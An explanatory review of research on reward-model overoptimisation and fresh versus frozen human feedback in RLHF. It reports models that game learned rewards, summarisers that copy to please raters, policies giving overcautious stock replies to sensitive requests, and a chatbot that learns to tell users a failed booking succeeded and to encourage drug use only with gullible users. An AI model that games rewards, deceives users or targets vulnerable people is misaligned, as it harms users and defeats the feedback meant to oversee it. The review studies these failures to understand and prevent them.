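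The frozen reward model had been good enough for the agent it was trained alongside. A new agent played the game differently and found errors that the first agent had never exposed, or that later labels had not fully removed. A reward model trained on many labels, even many on-policy labels, can therefore still be unsafe to optimise against once the labelling stops.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the loopholes to timing errors. In most games the reward model matched the true score reasonably well over 1,000 steps of play, but less closely over 25 steps. If the reward model gives the reward for a point slightly too early, for example, an agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly without ever scoring the point.

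The researchers found persistent exploitation only when feedback was frozen. When labels kept arriving, the simulated rater could mark down an exploit as soon as it made up a significant share of the agent's play. Even then, some runs failed temporarily, with the score dropping while the predicted reward rose, especially when the researchers had added random errors to the labels. The coverage argument predicts this pattern.

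A faultless rater also leaves some errors in place, because a comparison gives the order of two clips but not the size of the difference. A clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when each is compared with a clip worth 10. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents never learned to resurface, with or without demonstrations and however many labels they had. One reason was that the comparisons did not show how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than continuing to shoot enemies. Another was that the researchers had turned the game into one continuous episode with only a small penalty for dying, and the extra time spent shooting made up for that penalty.

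### Four rounds with a language model

The Atari agents got new labels hundreds of times in a run, while developers of language models usually collect labels in a few large batches. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the closest test of that practice. Its design allowed for three possible outcomes: repeated rounds might eliminate overoptimisation, only postpone it, or replace each exploit with another.

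The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds it answered 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters compared its answers. A reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) learned from these comparisons, and the policy then trained against it. Most versions of the experiment had eight runs with different random seeds.

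The researchers let the policy move a long way from its starting point, which is a severe test of a reward model. Their KL weight $\beta$ was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. For an answer of the maximum length, 256 tokens (words or parts of words), that divergence means each token is on average about 2.2 times as probable under the trained policy as under the original.

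After one round of labelling, the policy's gold score collapsed below zero at divergences above about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive in every version that restarted the policy from the original model. The learned reward also came closer to the gold reward with each round. Fresh labels thus reduced the exploitation, and there was no sign of one exploit endlessly replacing another.

#### Why pooling the labels worked best

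Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on a mixed sample of 1,000 from all rounds so far, or on all comparisons so far. Using all comparisons gave the best gold scores, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the amount of data, since earlier research on single rounds had found that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation. By the fourth round the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Pooling probably also helped because the policy restarted from the original model in each round, so it again produced answers like those from earlier rounds as it trained towards high rewards. The old labels covered these answers, and the new labels covered the ones it produced late in training.

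The version that used only the latest labels is better evidence for the value of fresh labels, because it avoided the collapse without having more data. Its reward model had 1,000 comparisons in both the first and fourth rounds, and the main change was which policy's answers were compared. However, this version had only four runs, and three earlier sets of labels had helped shape the policy whose answers were judged in the fourth round. There was also no control that used 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers in a single round, so the results can't show how much of the pooled version's advantage came from fresh labels and how much from having more of them.

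Christiano and colleagues had made the opposite choice in Atari, keeping only the latest 3,000 labels so that the reward model would give enough weight to new behaviour. The two results are compatible, because discarding old labels does less harm when thousands remain, and labels on early play matter less for an agent that never restarts.

#### Why the gains flattened

Most versions improved little after the third round. As the learned reward approached the gold reward, new labels had fewer errors to correct. Each batch also added proportionally less to the pool, which doubled in the second round, grew by half in the third and by a third in the fourth. Because the policy always restarted from the same small model and trained for the same number of steps, there was also a limit to how much a better reward model could improve it.

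Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setup the researchers tried. They put the learned and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In each round, the two distributions first became more alike as the policy came to resemble the one whose answers the rater had just judged. They then diverged as training moved the policy beyond that point, fastest in the first round.

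The reward model's size probably mattered too. The gold model was about 100 times larger than the smaller reward model, which was unlikely to reproduce all its judgments. The larger reward model, with 160 million parameters, did consistently better. The extra size helped most when the researchers combined the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores or using the lowest.

Wolf and colleagues' results bear on alignment collapse, in which retraining reinforces a reward model's errors. In Gauthier and colleagues' simple simulation of it, the policy controls one useful quantity and one useless one, and standard repeated training leads it away from the best behaviour. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were very limited, which should make collapse more likely, yet retraining improved them overall. Collapse is therefore not inevitable even under unfavourable conditions, at least when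 developers restart the policy each round.

#### Why overoptimised policies did not recover

Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original model. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of sampling labels, policies that restarted improved every round.

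The rater judged the continued policy's bad answers correctly, and the reward model learned from those judgments, but the policy could no longer use the correction. Wolf and colleagues found that prolonged training had reduced the policy's entropy, meaning that it produced a narrower range of answers. Reinforcement learning can make good outputs more common only if the policy sometimes produces them.

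One compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final parameters. The resulting policy improved steadily on average and did better with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Fresh labels can therefore repair a reward model without repairing the policy that exploited it. Developers who discover an exploit late may have to return to an earlier model while keeping the labels that exposed the problem.

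Training can become unstable even with a constant supply of new labels. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. The simulated rater chose at random, with probabilities based on its own scores, so individual labels were noisy but not systematically wrong by its own standard. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance somewhat.

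The researchers solved this by changing the update. The original update made an answer more or less probable in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this answer beats the other one. They used $p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, with a small positive $\epsilon$, so that each pair of answers got slightly more encouragement than discouragement. This prevented the failure without any change to the labels, which suggests that the training method, rather than an undetected exploit, caused it.

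### Fresh outputs without fresh judgments

Comparisons of "online" and "offline" training often seem to support the exposure argument, but many of them collect no new judgments from the simulated rater. In an influential example, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled four public datasets of paired answers, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy generated new answers, and a frozen preference model that had been trained on the same pairs chose between them.

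The table shows how this differs from the other experiments.

| Experiment | Policy learns from its own new outputs | Gold rater judges new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, offline | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues, online | Yes | No |
| Christiano and colleagues, early labels only | Yes | No |
| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen reward model | Yes | No |
| Ibarz and colleagues, normal training | Yes | Yes, throughout |
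| Wolf and colleagues, later rounds | Yes | Yes, once per round |

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither could do better just by moving further from it. The online policy generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak performance on all four datasets, although the difference in peaks was small for harmlessness and chat. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training. Both kinds of policy eventually overoptimised.

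The gold rater had given both methods exactly the same information, so the researchers looked for other reasons for the gap. They tested several:

- Coverage: they saved everything the online policy had generated, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. This helped little, except on the chat dataset, where it closed much of the gap. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did, which suggests that answers need to come from roughly the current policy.
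- Quality: they had the fully trained online policy write new pairs, and the gold model labelled them. An offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model.
- Accuracy: the separate preference model was better than the offline policy at predicting which answer the gold model would choose. But among offline policies, more accurate prediction did not go with better answers.
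- Loss function and size: the gap persisted when they changed the training objective and when they used larger policies.

What did help offline training was data from a source close to the starting policy, which resembles the first stage of online training.

The coverage result is only weak evidence against the theory that fresh outputs help by covering more of what the policy does, because the labels in the shuffled dataset came from the learned preference model rather than the gold model. The quality experiment is more relevant because the gold model judged the new answers, so the labels were correct. The answers were also good, but they hardly helped a policy that wrote quite different ones. Judgments of a stronger model's outputs are therefore a poor substitute for judgments of the policy's own.

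Tang and colleagues' main result is that part of the advantage of online training comes from letting the policy learn from its own outputs, even if nobody judges them. If a study introduces both training on the policy's own outputs and new judgments of them, the whole improvement can't be attributed to raters catching exploits. They also found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. New gold labels are meant to correct this decline, but the experiment did not include any.

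### Does a cautious start protect against exploits?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that exploitation gets worse when the policy is kept close to its reference model before online training, a precaution developers might take if fresh labels are unavailable. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, by direct preference optimisation at three levels of caution ($\beta$ of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where higher values keep the policy closer to the reference). Each version then trained online against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

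The reward models learned from a fixed set of general chat preferences and were never retrained, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of fresh judgments. It is also weak evidence for its claim. Sahoo and colleagues report one result for each of the three levels of caution, with no error bars, and three unrelated numbers would be in rising order by chance one time in six. They also made the KL penalty in the online phase proportional to the same $\beta$, so the three versions differed in their online training as well as their starting point.

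The damage measure has a more serious problem. It starts from the gap

$$G(t) = \frac{\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{\bar r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{true}}(0)| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(t)$ is the average learned reward at step $t$, $\bar r_{\text{true}}(t)$ is accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number, about $10^{-7}$, that prevents division by zero. Damage is the total of the gap over time, counting only the moments when it is positive. But the gap was mostly negative, which by this definition means that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward, relative to where each began. In the least cautious run it fell as low as −3 million. A number of that size would result if the run's first accuracy measurement happened to be zero and a later one was around 36%. Any correct answers after that would make the gap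 hugely negative and count as no damage at all, so the least cautious policy could have looked safe because of one bad starting measurement.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the data either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes the reward models easier to exploit by narrowing the range of the policy's outputs. But entropy was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with $\beta$. The question is reasonable, but this experiment doesn't answer it.

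### The same games with human annotators

Ibarz and colleagues also repeated their Atari experiment with people in place of the program. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and they judged new clips about every six hours during training. Agents trained on their labels did better than agents trained on simulated labels in only one game, Beamrider. They performed similarly in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

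Random mistakes explain part of this. The annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of the comparisons. When the researchers added errors at that rate to simulated labels, performance fell substantially in Montezuma's Revenge but little in most other games.

The other cause was systematic. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. To encourage exploration, they also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

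Each of these preferences makes sense for a clip lasting less than two seconds. Hitting the ball is usually good play, and someone who sees only the hit cannot tell that the agent dropped the previous ball to get it. Rewarding intermediate steps can also work well. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels beat simulated ones on a four-legged robot task, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips of the robot standing upright.

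Stale feedback cannot explain the pits in these runs, because the annotators kept judging the current agent's play. Their labels did not remove the pits, and the researchers identified the problem by comparing the learned rewards with the game's score. In Pong, though, doubling the number of human labels improved play significantly. There was only one human run for each game and number of labels, and none in which the human labels were frozen. The results therefore show that a bad habit can survive fresh feedback, but not that the feedback made it stronger.

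### What a faultless rater rules out

A simulated rater that uses the true score never prefers an exploit to better behaviour. In the formula for the exploit's share, $p$ is therefore always below one half, so accurate labels can only make the exploit rarer. These experiments can show feedback exposing an exploit, or failing to expose it because the reward model is too simple or the policy has become too narrow. They cannot show feedback amplifying an exploit of the rater's mistakes, because the simulated rater makes none.

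This limit is easy to overlook with language models. The gold models are themselves trained on preference data, whereas a game's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the play. The gold model that Wolf and colleagues used learned from human judgments and may well have inherited some of the judges' weaknesses. If so, a policy that exploited those weaknesses would appear to improve.

To observe amplification, researchers need a rater who can make mistakes and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the rater. The Atari experiments with human raters had both, almost by accident. The five-round experiment in *Alignment Tampering* also had both, since it used GPT-4.1 to rank the answers and measured the bias separately.

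## Experiments with paid human raters

Three projects between 2019 and 2022 used paid people to judge language models, and in all three the raters preferred the models trained with feedback on newer outputs. This does little to settle whether such feedback exposes exploits or amplifies them, because raters would prefer the new model whether the new labels removed tricks they dislike or taught the model what they fall for. The useful evidence is therefore in the researchers' other measurements.

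### Fresh and fixed labels for summaries

Ziegler and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best one.

In the online version, the reward model first learned from labels on the starting model's summaries. The policy then wrote two million summaries during training, and the raters judged a steady sample of the latest ones. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. In the offline version, the raters judged only the starting model's summaries. Both versions used 60,000 labels.

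For the final test, both versions summarised 1,024 texts from each dataset, and three raters voted on each pair of summaries. The online summariser won on 64% of the Reddit posts and 65% of the news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, with no explanation for the difference. The 64% figure comes from the table of full results and is probably safer to use.

With 1,024 texts, sampling error is only a point or two. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, and Ziegler and colleagues say that it is considerable and that repeating runs with human raters is expensive. On the Reddit posts, their online summariser trained with 60,000 labels lost 60% of the time to one trained with 30,000. More labels should not make a summariser worse, so chance differences between runs can apparently move these results by ten points. The online advantage was 14 or 15 points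 and appeared on both datasets, so it is probably real, but it isn't much larger than that variation.

Fresh labels made little or no difference on two easier tasks, in which the model continued a passage of fiction and raters picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive continuation. With 5,000 labels each, the online version won 50% of the comparisons for cheerfulness and 52% for description. The coverage argument can explain this. A model can write more cheerfully without changing its outputs much, so a reward model trained only on the starting model's outputs remains reliable.

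### A summariser that copied

The online summariser had mostly stopped summarising and instead copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. It copied selectively, rarely taking the opening of a post that began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". But the starting model also skipped greetings, so the raters' feedback may not have caused this selectivity.

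The starting model began its summary with the first three words of the text for 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news articles. After training, it did so for 28.3% and 77.6%, a roughly thirtyfold rise in the odds in both cases. At the KL weight used for news articles, optimal training would produce that increase if such summaries scored only a third of a standard deviation higher than others.

Raters preferred the copied summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying and offered two explanations.

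One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to mark down information that did not appear in the text and did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and counted those that made only supported statements:

| Summariser | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
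| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with raters' feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained with raters' feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often swapped people's names or merged sentences into false statements. Raters preferred the copier to the model in the third row 80% and 74% of the time, and they were following their instructions when they did so.

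The other explanation is that many raters looked mainly for copying. Copying is quick to check, so raters who use it as a shortcut can get through more work. Ziegler and colleagues think accuracy alone cannot explain why raters also preferred copied text to the human-written references. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), says only that the models learned to copy because raters, who had been asked only to ensure accuracy, liked sentences copied wholesale.

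The references are a weak benchmark, though. The Reddit references are whatever the poster wrote, and the one for a long post about a favourite singer reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A rater could prefer three copied sentences to that without relying on a shortcut.

The paper's appendix has better evidence that the raters shared a criterion of their own. Raters and researchers judged the same 100 sets of four summaries, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, a researcher and a rater 38%, and two raters 46%. If raters had chosen like a researcher some of the time and at random otherwise, they would have agreed with each other only about 30% of the time, so they were probably applying a standard the researchers didn't share. On the cheerfulness task, the equivalent figures (62%, 44% and 38%) are close to what random mistakes would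 produce.

This inference depends on the appendix being right, because the paper's main text puts agreement between researchers and raters at 46%. It also doesn't show that the shared standard was copying. But all these summaries came from the starting model, so if the raters shared a bias, they had it before the policy learned from their feedback.

Whether copying counts as a rater exploit depends on the standard. An accurate extract was often the best summary available under the written instructions, but the raters rewarded the wrong thing by the researchers' own idea of a good summary, and frequent feedback on new outputs did not correct this. Ziegler and colleagues do not compare the online and offline summarisers when they discuss copying, so their study provides no evidence that fresh labels made it worse. They do say that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate, which suggests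 that it copied less.

### Checking raters while the model changes

The researchers noticed the copying too late to change the runs. They say online collection made quality control harder, so that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior". This was partly because a bad rater's labels could enter training before anyone had reviewed them.

Scale AI tested its raters by mixing in questions on which several trusted raters had already agreed, using summaries from the starting model. At first nobody could tell a test question from a real one, but as training changed the policy, its summaries began to look different from those in the test questions. A careless rater could then, in principle, answer the test questions carefully and rush the rest. The theory leaves out this drawback of on-policy feedback, that test questions become outdated as the policy changes.

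The test had another weakness that would have existed with fixed data too. Its correct answers were whatever the trusted raters agreed on, so if those raters also liked copying, the test would have favored raters who shared that preference and filtered out some who didn't.

In an earlier version of the project, raters scored outputs from 1 to 10. The scores drifted during training as raters got used to the newer outputs, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, simple strategies could get past the quality checks. Comparisons removed the need for a steady scale, but a rater's standard for which output is better can still change.

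The offline summariser had some of the same problems. The researchers had expected to need online collection, so they gathered the offline labels under the same demand for fast turnaround. An offline summariser trained on labels collected slowly, with more checking, might have performed better against the online one.

### The run with a reversed reward

Ziegler and colleagues also describe an accident. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to produce cheerful text. Normally this would have led to gibberish, because the reversed reward would also have pushed the model away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the KL penalty as well, so in effect the model learned to maximise

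$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training pushed the model toward fluent text with the lowest possible score. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

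The raters' standards were sound and explicit text is easy to recognise, but rejecting it could not help. Both arguments about feedback assume that a label pushes the policy in the direction the rater intended. With the sign reversed, each new rejection would have pushed it the opposite way. The question format made things worse, because a rater shown four obscene continuations still had to pick the best one and could not mark them all as unacceptable.

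Ziegler and colleagues suggest something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. A rater with such a cord could have ended the run without understanding the bug. The cord would also help with exploits, since a rater who notices something odd may have no way to express it by choosing between outputs. It would not have stopped the copying, because the raters did not object to it.

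### Larger batches and closer contact with raters

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first project, tried to make the raters' idea of a good summary match their own. They moved to large batches and got to know the raters. New raters went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, because ambiguities are easy to miss afterward. The researchers held office hours and video calls, kept the good raters for the whole project and dismissed the worst.

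Training on feedback did not make the final models copy much more from the posts. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that also appear, in the same order, in the post. This share fell from 49% to 46% for their larger model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, and rose from 49% to 53% for a smaller one. It was between 61% and 76% for GPT-style models without any fine-tuning.

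Besides using better raters, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on human-written summaries before collecting feedback. When Ziegler and colleagues had tried this fine-tuning with their original raters, the trained model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. So the different starting point, rather than the better raters, could explain most of the improvement.

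A better test of the raters is how they judged copied text that no model had written. In the first project, raters preferred a Reddit post's opening three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time. In the second, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. Some of the difference must come from the references, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed the very short ones and many other poor ones. But the results would also differ in this way if the first group of raters had been using a shortcut and the second had not.

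For news articles, the retrained raters still preferred the opening sentences, giving them an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the references. This surprised the researchers, so they went through 143 comparisons. Raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences in 20 of them. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because news sites write them for people who have already seen the headline. After reading these examples, the researchers concluded that the raters' preference was reasonable for news, although much the same preference may have been a mistake for Reddit posts.

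#### A bias towards length

The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens, because raters preferred them. After adjusting for length, raters chose the larger model's summaries over the references 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before the adjustment. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so the preference for length is partly legitimate.

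The reward model exaggerated people's preference for longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the reward model agreed with people almost exactly. Some of this exaggeration remained in the final reward model after several batches of fresh labels, which should remove an exaggeration like this.

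Only about 23% of the roughly 65,000 labels behind that reward model involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest were for comparisons among summaries from fine-tuned models, human-written references and the highest-scoring of several candidates. The project tested on-policy feedback only weakly, so the persistence of the length bias is not strong evidence against such feedback.

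#### Optimising too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing a policy more strongly against a frozen reward model. They took an earlier reward model, trained on about three quarters of the eventual labels, and trained several policies against it with progressively weaker KL penalties. Raters compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually, the predicted preference was negatively correlated with the raters' actual preference.

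The raters recognised the bad summaries, so these were reward-model exploits, which new labels should be able to correct. The researchers collected about 17,500 more labels before training the final reward model, and more than 8,000 of them compared two summaries from policies trained against the earlier reward model. But those summaries came from moderately optimised policies, with a KL divergence of about 9 or 19, whereas the most extreme policy in the test had reached about 250. The researchers plotted the decline under reinforcement learning only for the earlier reward model, so it is unknown how far the new labels postponed it.

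The developers kept the final policies at divergences of 14 and 18, so much of the protection came from their choice of where to stop.

### Weekly updates to a chat assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment at Anthropic with more frequent updates to a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Raters talked with the assistant and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers collected 44,000 of these comparisons with an early model that had not learned from feedback, and another 52,000 with a system that wrote several replies, usually 16, and showed the one its reward model scored highest. Then, for about five weeks, they gave raters newly trained policies roughly every week and collected 22,000 more comparisons.

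Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on all of this data to one trained without the weekly data. But the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test with two policies trained under identical settings. One learned from the 44,000 early comparisons, and the other from the same number drawn equally from the three sources. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

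This rules out the quantity of data as the explanation. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because only a third of the mixture came from them and another third came from the best-of-16 system. Comparing mixtures with and without the weekly third would have been more informative. The researchers also warn that the raters probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more careful as well as more recent. And the judges came from the same pool of raters, who would be expected to like an assistant trained more closely on their tastes.

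#### Predictions at high scores

The researchers' reward models were very well calibrated on the fixed helpfulness data, meaning that replies given a 75% chance of winning won about 75% of the time. But accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, where there were few examples to learn from. The researchers wanted the weekly policies to supply fresh examples of this kind.

The later comparisons were harder to judge. The final reward model picked the reply that raters preferred 74% of the time on the earliest data, 70% on the best-of-16 data and 67% on the weekly data. Some decline is natural, since two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

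More seriously, raters found that the final policies had improved, but much less than this reward model predicted. The researchers traced a significant part of the gap to how the conversations were produced. In training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while the raters talked with the tested policies from the beginning. The rest of the gap is consistent with the policy having found replies that the reward model overrated. Five weeks of new labels had not made the reward model reliable through one more round of training, which is what the theory predicts for training that continues after the last labels arrive.

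Another of their tests shows how a check can miss rater exploits altogether. They split the fixed data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the reward models. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of one half of the data. But the same raters had labelled both halves, so a trick that worked on the raters would have scored well with both reward models and produced no gap between their scores.

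#### What raters let through

The researchers told raters that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest replies. Raters still often preferred replies with links that did not work, although they could have checked by clicking. By the standard in the instructions, this is a simple rater exploit. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, and the raters agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons.

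Nobody reported whether dead links became more or less common over the five weeks. The researchers' one measure of honesty that didn't depend on their raters was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Feedback training improved the larger models' scores on it, but those models had learned only from the fixed data, so the result cannot show how the weekly updates affected honesty.

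The researchers also found a problem that the raters' labels were poorly suited to correct. At an earlier stage, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. For the harmlessness data, raters had tried to provoke the assistant and picked the *more* harmful of two replies. The labels therefore taught the reward model what to avoid but very little about what a good reply to a sensitive question looks like, so a safe stock answer scored well.

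The researchers themselves noticed the stock answers, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. Frequent feedback corrects only what raters are asked about, and the weekly data contained no harmlessness comparisons, so it could not have exposed the stock answers in the kind of conversation that had produced them.

### How reliable the raters were as the models changed

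To see whether raters catch more or fewer exploits over time, one would need their error rate in each round, measured against a standard that does not come from them. None of the three projects has this. Wolf and colleagues measured every round of their simulation, but their rater was right by definition. What the projects with people do report is how often raters agreed with researchers, mostly on outputs from before the main training:

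| Project | Outputs compared | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit posts | Starting model's | 38% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Fine-tuned starting model's | 77% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, weakest raters on the hardest pairs | Both from one trained policy | About 65% | 50% |
| Anthropic's assistant | From the data collected before weekly updates | About 63% | 50% |

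Only the third row concerns a policy trained on feedback. Raters appear less reliable there, where on-policy feedback most needs them to be reliable, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on pairs of summaries from such a policy. The low agreement could mean that raters were fooled, or that two summaries from the same well-trained policy were about equally good. The raters also agreed less among themselves, 60% of the time on the larger trained policy's summaries compared with 71% before it learned from feedback, though the 60% figure is uncertain by about six points.

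In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included some comparisons between the fine-tuned starting model and the human-written references, and they tracked how often raters chose each over time. The rate stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the raters' general standards did not drift. These comparisons provide little evidence about exploits, because a trick that the policy learned later would never appear in them.

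In the Atari games with human annotators, the game's score provided an outside standard. Summaries and conversations have no such score, so someone has to read the outputs and judge them. Ziegler and colleagues did this routinely during their experiments because they trusted themselves to attempt the task honestly. But they felt uneasy about offering their own judgments as evidence, and left them out of the paper except for the accuracy counts.

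## Experiments with raters that can be fooled

The projects with paid raters had no outside standard for judging the quality of summaries or conversations. Several other experiments had one, because the researchers chose tasks with known answers or designed the raters' mistakes themselves.

### Learning from users' thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated a chatbot that learns from its users. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up to especially good conversations and a thumbs down to especially bad ones. The researchers trained it on these ratings before the next round. They used the ratings directly, without a reward model, so any exploit had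 to work on the simulated users themselves.

They built four settings:

- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and likes replies that support this.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentions the error.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience in the simulation, which can raise their later ratings.
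- In political conversations, the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

The starting model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, which became more extreme as training continued. In the booking conversations it told users that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

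The simulated users were designed to prefer the harmful replies, so their ratings could not have corrected the model. It was unclear whether training would find these replies, because the starting model hardly ever gave them and the training method tries new behaviour only through random sampling. The researchers were surprised at how quickly it succeeded.

The booking setting is the most realistic of the four because a hidden error can mislead any user, however sensible. It has the same structure as the hidden installation failure that Lang and colleagues analysed.

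### Why 2% of users were enough

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user, because most people would not approve of a therapist encouraging drug use. "Gameable" users, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, still approved of harmful encouragement. The other users, whose descriptions implied that they made their own decisions, gave sensible ratings.

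Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour with them and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions did not portray these users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

In this experiment, 98% of the users disliked the behaviour and rated it accordingly, but their ratings did not protect the other 2%. An invented example shows why. Suppose gameable users prefer the harmful reply 90% of the time and everyone else prefers it 10% of the time. If the model can't tell users apart, only the average preference of 11.6% matters. That is far below one half, so training makes the harmful reply rarer. If the model can tell them apart, it learns each group's preference separately, so the harmful reply takes over in conversations with gameable users and disappears from the rest.

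The majority's ratings correct the model's behaviour, but only towards the majority. Those users then stop seeing the harmful replies, so their later ratings contain no evidence about those replies. The only users who still see the replies approve of them. Feedback can expose an exploit only if someone who would reject it sees it, and targeting prevents this.

A developer who reads the conversations could still notice the problem. If every conversation with a gameable user goes wrong, a random sample of 100 therapy conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one that did. But if only one in a thousand conversations in a general-purpose product is a therapy conversation, the chance for a sample of 100 falls to about 0.2%.

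Paid raters are harder to target. They usually judge conversations that someone else had with the model, so the conversation contains no information about the person who will rate the answer, and the model can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection is weaker when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for Anthropic's chat assistant.

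### Adding safety data and a second judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first added examples from two existing safety datasets to every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples came from fixed collections of judgments about other conversations, so they are unlikely to have covered the new behaviour.

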